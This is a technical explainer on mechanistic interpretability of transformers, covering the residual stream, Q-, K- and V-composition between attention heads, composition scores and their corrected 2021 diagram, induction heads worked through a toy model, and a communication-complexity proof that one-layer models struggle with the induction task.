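# Multi-layer circuits in transformers: how attention heads and MLP sublayers work together through the residual stream

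## What is a circuit in a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the network's internal parts produce those scores. Much of its work is about circuits. A circuit is a small set of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, which can be as simple as making a verb agree with its subject.

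### One token's way through the model

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates subject-verb agreement with the phrase "The keys on the cabinet". The next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys", three places before "cabinet". Suppose the model predicting that word is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but circuit researchers have studied it more than any other model. It is a decoder-only transformer, meaning that each position in the text can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones.

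The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in an embedding matrix, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps updating at each token position.

Twelve layers follow, each with an attention sublayer and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer contains twelve attention heads. At the "cabinet" position, each head takes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones, and adds a result to the "cabinet" vector. A head that put most of its weight on "keys" could carry over the fact that the subject is plural. The MLP sublayer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 neuron values, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to each, multiplies by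 a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds those to the stream. It works on one position at a time, so at "cabinet" it can use only the information already there.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "cabinet" into about 50,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the model has processed the sentence correctly, "are" has a higher logit than "is".

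### The stream as a sum

Each sublayer adds its output and replaces nothing. Writing $x_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, one layer does the following, in the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

Substitute the same expression for $x_{\ell-1}$, then for $x_{\ell-2}$, and so on down to the embedding $x_0$, and the stream becomes a plain sum:

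$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(x_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(x'_k)\Big).$$

The MLP sublayer in layer 10 receives the output of layer 1 as directly as the output of layer 9, because both are terms in the sum it takes as input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. What one component writes stays there unless a later one cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

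The residual stream is crowded because an MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times more neurons upstream than dimensions to carry their results. The stream's individual coordinates mean little, since rotating the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match would give the same model. Whether one component affects a later one depends on which directions the first writes along and which directions the second reads.

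Before each sublayer takes its input, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of these steps except the division are fixed affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), which one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the vector by a single number that depends on everything in the stream at that position. The terms therefore still add up, but the size of each term's contribution depends partly on the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that run through different layers.

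### What one attention head computes

Each head has four weight matrices. The head computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, from the stream vector $x_j$ at every position $j$. It also computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, at the current position $i$. In GPT-2 small, each key, value and query is a vector of 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$, is the score for how strongly position $i$ should attend to position $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores for all $j \le i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and the fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, maps the average back to 768 numbers.

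Textbooks usually present the last step differently. They stack the averages of all twelve heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. They aren't. Cut the large matrix into twelve blocks, one for each head, and ordinary block multiplication gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & \cdots & W_O^{12}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

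The stacked version gives the same numbers and runs faster. On the right-hand side, each head adds its own term to the stream, so we can treat a single head as a unit. The attention term in the sum above therefore splits into twelve terms, one per head.

Queries, keys and values are also less fundamental than they look. Substituting their definitions gives

$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top \underbrace{W_Q^\top W_K}_{W_{QK}}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \underbrace{W_O W_V}_{W_{OV}}\, x_j.$$

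Two products of weights therefore determine what a head does. The QK matrix controls where the head attends, and the OV matrix controls what it copies from the attended position and in what form it writes it. In the running example, a suitable QK matrix would give a high score to the pair "cabinet" and "keys", and a suitable OV matrix would pick out the plural part of the "keys" vector and write it along directions that later help the model predict "are". Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. A head therefore reads from and writes to only small subspaces of the residual stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap.

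Elhage and colleagues rely heavily on a practical benefit of this split. They run the model once, record the attention weights, and hold them fixed. If we ignore layer normalisation, each head's output is then a linear function of the residual stream, because the head's only nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights. This method does not work for MLP sublayers, because they apply a GeLU between their input and output matrices.

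Barez and colleagues list several variants of transformer components in newer models, including Llama 3's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their key and value matrices. Each head still adds its own term to the residual stream.

### The graph and its 32,491 edges

With the stream written as a sum, we can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP sublayers, the embedding and the output. An edge from one node to another means that the first node's output is a term in the second node's input. The edge has no dedicated weight in the model. Since the stream keeps every term, each node has an edge to every later node, however many layers lie between them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges among themselves, but they all feed that layer's MLP sublayer.

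We can count the edges in GPT-2 small by counting the possible sources for each component. A head in the first layer has one, the embedding. Each layer adds thirteen more (twelve heads and an MLP sublayer), so a head in the twelfth layer has $1 + 11 \times 13 = 144$. The usual count multiplies a head's sources by three, because an earlier output can enter the head through its queries, keys or values, with quite different effects. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, the totals are as follows.

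| Edges into | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads, three inputs each | $3 \times 12 \times \sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1 + 13\ell)$ | 31,320 |
| 12 MLP sublayers | $\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(13 + 13\ell)$ | 1,014 |
| the output | $1 + 144 + 12$ | 157 |
| **Total** | | **32,491** |

Hanna and colleagues give a figure of 32,491 edges, which researchers still use. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scores all of them in what it calls a 156-node graph. The 156 nodes are the heads and MLP sublayers, but the edge total must also include the edges that leave the embedding and those that enter the output. Over 96 per cent of the edges run into attention heads because there are many heads and each has three inputs. This does not show that heads matter more than MLP sublayers.

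Some edges are easy to interpret. The edge from the embedding directly to the output skips all twelve layers, so it can only use the current token to adjust the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path often helps predict word pairs that don't follow from general grammatical rules, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. For CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 layers of 40 heads each, the same calculation gives 3,877,661 edges, which matches the 3.88 million that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*.

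### From the graph to a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, made up of the nodes and edges that produce a given behaviour. GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ possible sets of edges, so the definition also needs a criterion for which set counts as the circuit for a behaviour such as subject-verb agreement.

Definitions of a circuit differ more than their wording suggests. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) requires a sparse subgraph that suffices to reproduce the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues describe the common usage as the *minimal* subgraph that behaves as the whole model does on the task. A subgraph could well suffice to produce an answer that the full model also reaches by a second route,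 and it would then be odd to call the subgraph alone responsible. Sufficiency is easier to check, though. Because the residual stream is additive, a node's input is a sum, so one can keep the terms that arrive along the circuit's edges and replace the rest with their values on a contrasting prompt, here "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as before, researchers call the circuit faithful.

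The term "behaviour" also needs defining. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the circuit behind a capability, using a dataset of similar prompts to represent it, from work that traces how the model answered one particular prompt. A connection that matters for a single sentence about keys may matter little for agreement in general.

Olah and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "circuit" in *Zoom In* for networks that classify images, before it was applied to language models. They claimed that these networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect the features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In a vision model, researchers can directly inspect the weights between two neurons. Elhage and colleagues cite the example of two curve-detecting neurons, one of which excites the other along the tangent of the curve.

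This is harder to do in transformers, because no single weight matrix links a head in layer 2 to an MLP sublayer in layer 9, and the attention weights change with every text. Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, addressed this with the algebra set out above, which they worked out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP sublayers. They called the lack of MLP sublayers "a major weakness of our work". They also used "circuit" in a narrower sense, calling the QK and OV products, once extended out to the tokens, a head's "QK circuit" and "OV circuit". Wang and colleagues then applied the subgraph definition to GPT-2 small, with heads as the nodes, and said that this is coarser than the 2020 definition, whose nodes were features.

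The analyst chooses what counts as a node. If each sublayer is one node with one input, GPT-2 small has 325 edges. If the attention sublayers are split into heads, but each head's queries, keys and values are kept together, it has 11,611. Nodes can also be finer, such as individual neurons, learned features, or a separate copy of each head at each token position. The choice affects how impressive a result sounds. Wang and colleagues traced one behaviour, picking the right name to complete a sentence, to 26 attention heads, which is 18 per cent of the heads in the model. They count pairs of a head and a token position instead, and by that measure the same circuit is 1.1 per cent of the total.

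## How does a later head read what an earlier head wrote?

An earlier component writes to the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O$, and a later one reads the stream through an input matrix $W_I$. If we ignore layer normalisation, the later component receives $W_I W_O$ times whatever the earlier one computed internally, because the stream is a sum. Elhage and colleagues call $W_I W_O$ the virtual weights between the two components, since the model stores only $W_I$ and $W_O$ and we have to compute their product.

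Between two MLP sublayers, the virtual weights form a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, with one entry for each pair of neurons. Each entry is the dot product of the direction the first neuron writes to and the direction the second reads from. If the entry is zero, the first neuron has no direct effect on the second. An attention head has three input matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so a pair of heads has three sets of virtual weights, each 64 by 64.

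### Sharing the stream

Each head uses only small subspaces of the stream, so two heads can interact strongly or not at all. If the first head's output subspace is orthogonal to everything the second head reads, the virtual weights are all zero and nothing passes directly between them. If the output subspace coincides with the one the second head's keys read from, the keys can read everything the first head wrote. Layers can therefore send different information to different later layers through the same vector. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

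The residual stream has too few dimensions for every head to have a private subspace. In GPT-2 small, twelve heads with 64 dimensions each would fill the 768-dimensional stream, and the model has 144 heads. The token embeddings need room as well, although Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, so the useful test is whether a given pair of heads overlaps more than expected by chance.

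### Three ways to use an earlier head's output

Elhage and colleagues name the three possibilities after the input matrix that reads the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head uses that output to compute its queries. In K-composition and V-composition, it uses the output to compute its keys and values, respectively.

In the earlier example, "The keys on the cabinet", suppose a later head at "cabinet" must retrieve the fact that the subject is plural. In Q-composition, an earlier head at "cabinet" could have attended to "on" and recorded that "cabinet" belongs to a prepositional phrase. The later head's query could then use that record to match a noun before the preposition. In K-composition, an earlier head at "keys" could have recorded that this noun follows the opening word of the sentence. If the later head's key vectors read that record, the word "keys" becomes easier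 to find. In V-composition, an earlier head could have copied the plural marking from "keys" to "on", and the later head could then attend to "on" and retrieve it there. These examples are invented, but *Talking Heads* gives real cases from GPT-2 small, which come up below.

### Expanding the logits

The three compositions also appear as terms in an expansion. Take a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP sublayers, layer normalisation or biases. Let $x_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and let superscripts 1 and 2 mark the two heads. After the first layer the stream at position $i$ is

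$$x_i^{(1)} = x_i + \sum_j A^1_{ij}\, W^1_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The second head does the same thing to $x^{(1)}$, and the unembedding $W_U$ turns the result into logits. Multiplying everything out gives four terms:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U x_i + \sum_j A^1_{ij} W_U W^1_{OV} x_j + \sum_j A^2_{ij} W_U W^2_{OV} x_j + \sum_j (A^2A^1)_{ij}\, W_U W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct path, which skips both heads. The next two each pass through one head. In the last term, head 1 moves information from position $j$ to position $k$, and head 2 then moves it from $k$ to $i$. Summing over all $k$ is matrix multiplication, so the two attention patterns combine into the product $A^2A^1$. With twelve heads in each layer, the same expansion has $1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169$ terms.

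The last term, V-composition, has the same form as the term for a single head, with an attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and an OV matrix $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$ of rank at most 64. The pattern's weights are positive, sum to one and cover only the current and earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the pair of heads a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this. A head that finds the subject of a clause could also combine with one that finds the previous clause to give "the subject of the previous clause".

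The number of virtual heads also grows quickly with chain length. GPT-2 small has 9,504 chains of two heads and 380,160 chains of three. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads suit small jobs, such as carrying the tense of a passage, for which a full head with 64 dimensions would be wasteful. But a virtual head has no weights of its own, so training can't adjust its pattern without also changing what the real heads that form it do elsewhere.

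### Expanding the attention scores

The logit expansion treats $A^2$ as given, so it hides whatever head 1 did to shape it. To see that, we expand the score with which head 2 at position $i$ attends to position $j$. Write $y_i = \sum_k A^1_{ik} W^1_{OV} x_k$ for head 1's output at position $i$, and leave out the constant $1/\sqrt{64}$. Then

$$s_{ij} = (x_i + y_i)^\top W^2_{QK}\,(x_j + y_j) = x_i^\top W^2_{QK} x_j + x_i^\top W^2_{QK}\, y_j + y_i^\top W^2_{QK}\, x_j + y_i^\top W^2_{QK}\, y_j .$$

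The first term does not involve head 1. The second is K-composition, and substituting for $y_j$ gives

$$x_i^\top W^2_{QK}\, y_j = \sum_k A^1_{jk}\; x_i^\top \big(W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\big)\, x_k .$$

The sum compares the token at $i$ with the tokens at the positions $k$ that head 1 attended to from $j$. Head 2 can thus attend to $j$ because of a token other than the one at $j$. The third term is Q-composition, in which head 1 has changed the query. The relevant product is $W_{QK}^{2\top} W^1_{OV}$, with a transpose because queries and keys multiply the QK matrix from opposite sides.

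In the fourth term, head 1 contributes to both sides. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that this term adds no channel of its own and that the term's normalised strength never exceeds that of the weaker one-sided channel. In GPT-2 small, its strength is at most 0.35 of that limit for every pair of heads.

V-composition chains two movements of information into another one, so it acts as an extra head, called a virtual head. Q- and K-composition let one head's output change where a later head attends. This effect can't be rewritten as an extra head, because the scores go through a softmax. The softmax exponentiates each score, so adding a term to $s_{ij}$ multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by a factor, and the normalisation then changes the weights on every other position too. Q- and K-composition therefore make a two-layer model more than a one-layer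 model with extra heads.

### Counting the pairs and scoring them

GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 head pairs. Each head pair has three channels, which makes 28,512 head-to-head edges, or 88 per cent of the 32,491 edges in the model's graph. Each of these head-to-head edges has its own 64-by-64 matrix, and there are too many to inspect by eye.

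Elhage and colleagues condense each one to a single number, the composition score. It uses the Frobenius norm, written $\|M\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$C_K = \frac{\|W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^2_{QK}\|_F\,\|W^1_{OV}\|_F}, \qquad C_Q = \frac{\|W^{2\top}_{QK}W^1_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^2_{QK}\|_F\,\|W^1_{OV}\|_F}, \qquad C_V = \frac{\|W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^2_{OV}\|_F\,\|W^1_{OV}\|_F}.$$

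The score lies between 0 and 1. Wang shows that its square is a weighted average of $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between a direction the later head reads and a direction the earlier head writes. The weights come from the squared singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix uses each direction. The score therefore reaches 1 only if both matrices use a single direction and the two directions coincide. Two heads that each spread their strength evenly over the same 64 dimensions score only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, even though they match perfectly.

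Wang also derives the chance level. If we rotate one of the two matrices at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$ for a stream of $d$ dimensions, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, the root-mean-square score for random orientations is therefore $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Even a score as low as 0.1 is nearly three times this chance level.

### A model small enough to multiply by hand

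In a small example, the residual stream has six dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens. The first three dimensions hold the current token, and the other three start at zero and later hold the previous token. We can choose the weights ourselves, writing $I$ for the 3-by-3 identity matrix and $0$ for a block of zeros.

Head 1 attends to the preceding token and copies its first block into the second block at the current position. Head 2 takes its queries from the first block, its keys from the second and its values from the first. Where head 2 writes makes no difference to its scores with head 1, so let it write to the first block. Then

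$$W^1_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0\\ I & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^2_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^2_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each of the three matrices contains three ones, so each has norm $\sqrt3$ and every denominator is 3.

| Channel | Product | Norm of product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$ | $\sqrt3$ | 0.577 |
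| Q-composition | $W^{2\top}_{QK}W^1_{OV} = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| V-composition | $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV} = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

The root-mean-square score for random orientations is $1/\sqrt6 = 0.408$, so the K-composition score is above chance and the other two are as low as possible. The product in the first row compares the token at $i$ with the token just before $j$ and gives a high score if they are the same. Head 2 therefore attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as an induction head does.

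The composition scores depend on where head 1 writes as well as on what it moves. If it copied the preceding token into the first block instead, K-composition would fall to 0, while Q- and V-composition would both rise to 0.577. Head 2 would receive the same information but use it to compute its queries and values rather than its keys.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds larger models on the same principle. It describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights and gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace with labelled dimensions. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. An MLP sublayer marks each "x" in the thirteenth dimension. An attention head then averages those marks over the positions so far and writes the fraction to the fourteenth. Like the toy model,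 the compiled models have no layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues note that such models are sparse and inefficient because no two variables share a dimension. Trained models rarely have room to keep every variable separate, so their scores are seldom exactly zero.

### The 2021 diagram and its correction

Elhage and colleagues computed the score between every first-layer head and every second-layer head in a trained two-layer attention-only model, and subtracted the average they had measured for random matrices of the same shape. One first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, fed the keys of several second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. The researchers reported no significant Q- or V-composition, and most heads seemed to take no part in composition.

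They later found a bug. To save computing time, they had written a library for products of low-rank matrices, and it reordered the factors in a cycle. That is legitimate for a trace or for eigenvalues, but it changes a Frobenius norm. For K-composition they had meant to compute the first of these expressions, and the library sometimes returned the second:

$$\|W_Q^{2\top}W_K^2\,W_O^1W_V^1\|_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W_K^2\,W_O^1W_V^1\,W_Q^{2\top}\|_F .$$

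The second expression contains $W_V^1W_Q^{2\top}$, so it is large only if the later head's queries read the same directions as the earlier head's values. This is true in the toy model, where both formulas give 0.577. If head 2 takes its queries from the second block instead of the first, its keys still read everything head 1 writes, so the correct score stays at 0.577, but the mistaken formula gives 0. With the bug, the score detected composition wired like that of induction heads but missed other kinds.

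In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as prominent as before, but more composition appears alongside it. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The main finding still holds, but the correction undermines the claim that K-composition with the previous-token head was the only composition in the model.

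Their evidence against V-composition also includes a test that doesn't depend on the diagram. They first ran the model and saved all the attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed and every head's output withheld from the residual stream, which left only the direct path, and saved what the heads would have written. In a third run they added those saved outputs back, which allowed paths through one head but not through two. Each further run allows paths one head longer, and the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) measures how much the longer paths contribute. Paths through two heads had a small effect. The bug affected only the diagram, so it doesn't change this result. The test can't measure Q- or K-composition, because the fixed patterns already contain their effects.

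Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed the K-composition score on a publicly available two-layer attention-only model. They expected both of its main previous-token heads to score high with its strongest induction head, but only one did, and many unrelated pairs also had fairly large scores. They attribute this to the weighting by singular values, which lets a few strong directions dominate. Their own measure drops the weighting and compares only the subspaces, and it picked out only the two expected pairs. Wang defends the weighting. If a head's keys read a direction that its queries never match, nothing written there can change the attention, yet a measure that treats all key directions alike still counts it. Wang is right about the mechanism, but on this small model the unweighted measure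 distinguished the expected pairs from the rest more clearly.

### K-composition is not always the one that matters

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on a tiny puzzle. Each sequence gives two names and then repeats one, and the model has to produce the other. Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key or value input, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent without Q-composition, 93 per cent without V-composition and 27 per cent without K-composition.

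That is nearly the reverse of what Elhage and colleagues reported, but the model is unusual. Its residual stream and each of its heads have eight dimensions, so neither head is confined to a small subspace and the two almost inevitably interact. Accuracy near zero is also worse than guessing among six names, so subtracting the output probably sends the second head to the wrong name rather than just depriving it of information. Still, the experiment shows that which channel a model relies on can depend on the task.

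GPT-2 small uses at least two of the channels when it completes a sentence with the right name. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports V-composition between head 0 in layer 3, which attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, and head 9 in layer 7, which is an inhibition head. Inhibition heads use Q-composition to change the queries of later heads that copy whichever name they attend to, which keeps those heads away from the repeated name. V-composition therefore matters for this task, even though most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small are below chance on that channel by Wang's scores.

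### Layer normalisation, rotary position and MLP sublayers

Trained models depart from this algebra in several places. Layer normalisation folds into the weights except for its division by $\sigma$, the spread of the stream's entries at a position. Wang points out that this division scales everything a reader receives at a position equally, so it does not change which writer is strongest there. But two heads with a composition score of zero can still interact slightly, because what the first writes changes $\sigma$ for the second. Folding also changes the scores, substantially according to Yamagiwa and colleagues, so scores from processed and unprocessed weights are not comparable.

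Position causes more trouble. GPT-2's position vectors sit in the stream, where any head can read them. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which leaves the stream alone. They rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, just before taking the dot product. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) gives the result: the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance. In the present notation,

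$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top M_{j-i} W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $M_{j-i}$ rotates pairs of coordinates, each pair at its own rate. The head has a different effective QK matrix for every distance, and so a different Q- and K-composition score for every distance. A score computed from $W_Q^\top W_K$ alone is the one for distance zero, where a token attends to itself. Some models soften the problem by rotating only part of each query and key. The attention score then splits, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, into a part that depends on distance and a part that depends only on content.

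V-composition is unaffected, because standard rotary encoding leaves the OV matrix fixed. *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values as well, which would make the OV matrix vary with distance too.

MLP sublayers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are the largest gap in this matrix algebra. The algebra works up to a neuron's input, where the product of the neuron's input weights and a head's OV matrix shows how strongly that head can excite the neuron. It also works from the neuron's output onwards, but it fails in between because the GeLU is nonlinear. Suppose an earlier head adds 1 to a neuron's input. If the other contributions total 3, the neuron's output rises by about 1. If they total −3, it falls by about 0.04. The head's effect on anything that reads the neuron therefore depends on what every other component wrote at that position, so no fixed matrix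 can represent the path. A composition score describes only the direct connection between two heads, and in GPT-2 small at least one MLP sublayer always sits between a head and any later head that reads its output.

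## How do two heads form an induction head, and why are two layers needed?

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the logit of "Dursley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, because the head takes the continuation from the text itself and doesn't depend on which words usually go together.

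When a token A is followed by B and later appears again, two heads in different layers work together to predict B. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one place back and writes that token into the residual stream, so the vector at B records that A came before it. The induction head, in the later layer, computes its keys from these records, which is called K-composition. At the second A, it forms its query from the current token, and the best match is the key at B. It therefore attends to B, and its OV matrix copies B in a form that raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues found that when the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

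### A run on four tokens

The six-dimensional toy model, with its separate blocks for the current and the previous token, can run this algorithm on the sequence "A B C A". If we multiply the induction head's QK matrix by 5, a match between the current token and a recorded predecessor scores 5, and anything else scores 0. At the last A, the head computes the following.

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Exponential of score | Attention |
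|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 148.4 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |

The exponentials add up to 151.4, so the attention to B is 148.4/151.4, or 98 per cent. The head writes 0.980 of B, 0.013 of A and 0.007 of C, and the model predicts B.

Without a start token in front of the text, the record at position 1 would not be empty. Softmax weights must sum to 1, and a previous-token head at the first position can only attend to itself, so it would record A as its own predecessor. Positions 1 and 2 would then tie, each getting just under 50 per cent of the induction head's attention.

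A match strength of 5 is also too weak for long texts. With 500 tokens and one match, the attention to B falls to 148.4/647.4, or 23 per cent, because the small weights on the other 499 tokens add up. Restoring it to 98 per cent requires a score of about 10.1, and the required score grows with the logarithm of the length. If A has occurred twice, followed once by B and once by C, the toy head divides its attention equally between B and C and predicts each with the same weight. In general, it predicts each token in proportion to how often that token has followed A so far.

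Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for models such as GPT-2 that keep position vectors in the residual stream. An early head could copy the position of the earlier A, and a later head could use it to attend to the next position. This would be Q-composition, so a head that behaves like an induction head need not use the mechanism described above.

### Checking the heads of a trained model

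In one of two tests of their account of the two-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help predict such a sequence, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token.

The second test used only the weights. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the algorithm needs two products to behave in a particular way:

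$$W_E^\top\, W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\, W^2_{OV}\, W_E .$$

Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first should give high scores when the current token matches the recorded predecessor, and the second should make an attended token raise its own logit. In the toy model they are $5I$ and $I$. In a trained model they are too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues looked at their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself. That multiple is the eigenvalue, and if it is positive, the combination reinforces itself. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

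The positive eigenvalues add evidence beyond the high K-composition scores by which Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads. A high score doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, because it measures only the size of a matrix product, which is the same for a matrix and its negative.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The matrix $\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 4\\ -2 & 5\end{bmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and describe positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying "on average". Together, the positive eigenvalues and the random-token test are good evidence for the algorithm in that model.

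### What a single layer lacks

In a one-layer model, a head at the second A computes its attention score for B from only those two tokens and their positions. The vector at B doesn't yet contain information about the token before it, so the score doesn't depend on whether B followed A.

Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models rely on what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. After "keep" and then "in", for example, such a model raises the probability of "mind". Ten of the twelve heads in their one-layer model mainly copied, raising the probability of tokens they attended to if those tokens could plausibly come next. This repetition is crude because a head's attention to an earlier token doesn't depend on what came before that token. Skip-trigrams also produce systematic mistakes. A single head that raises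 the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because its QK matrix never involves the third token and its OV matrix never involves the current one.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer would have to be very large to solve the induction heads task by any mechanism. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none.

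The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has an index. Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. Alice doesn't know the index, so she needs a different message for each of the $2^k$ strings, which takes at least $k$ bits.

Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's index is 2. They build the sequence

$$0\;\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?\;\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

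in which the bold symbols are Alice's and the rest are Bob's. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task must output 0 at the end, which is the bit Bob wants.

With one layer, Alice and Bob can divide the calculation between them. A head's output at the last position is a weighted average of values. Each weight and each value depends on the final question mark and on one other token with its position, so Alice can add up the contributions of her own tokens without knowing Bob's. She sends Bob the average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, and he combines them with his own. For $h$ heads with dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, her message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must also take at least $k$ bits, and the sequence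 has $n = 2k+1$ tokens. Therefore

$$hmp \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

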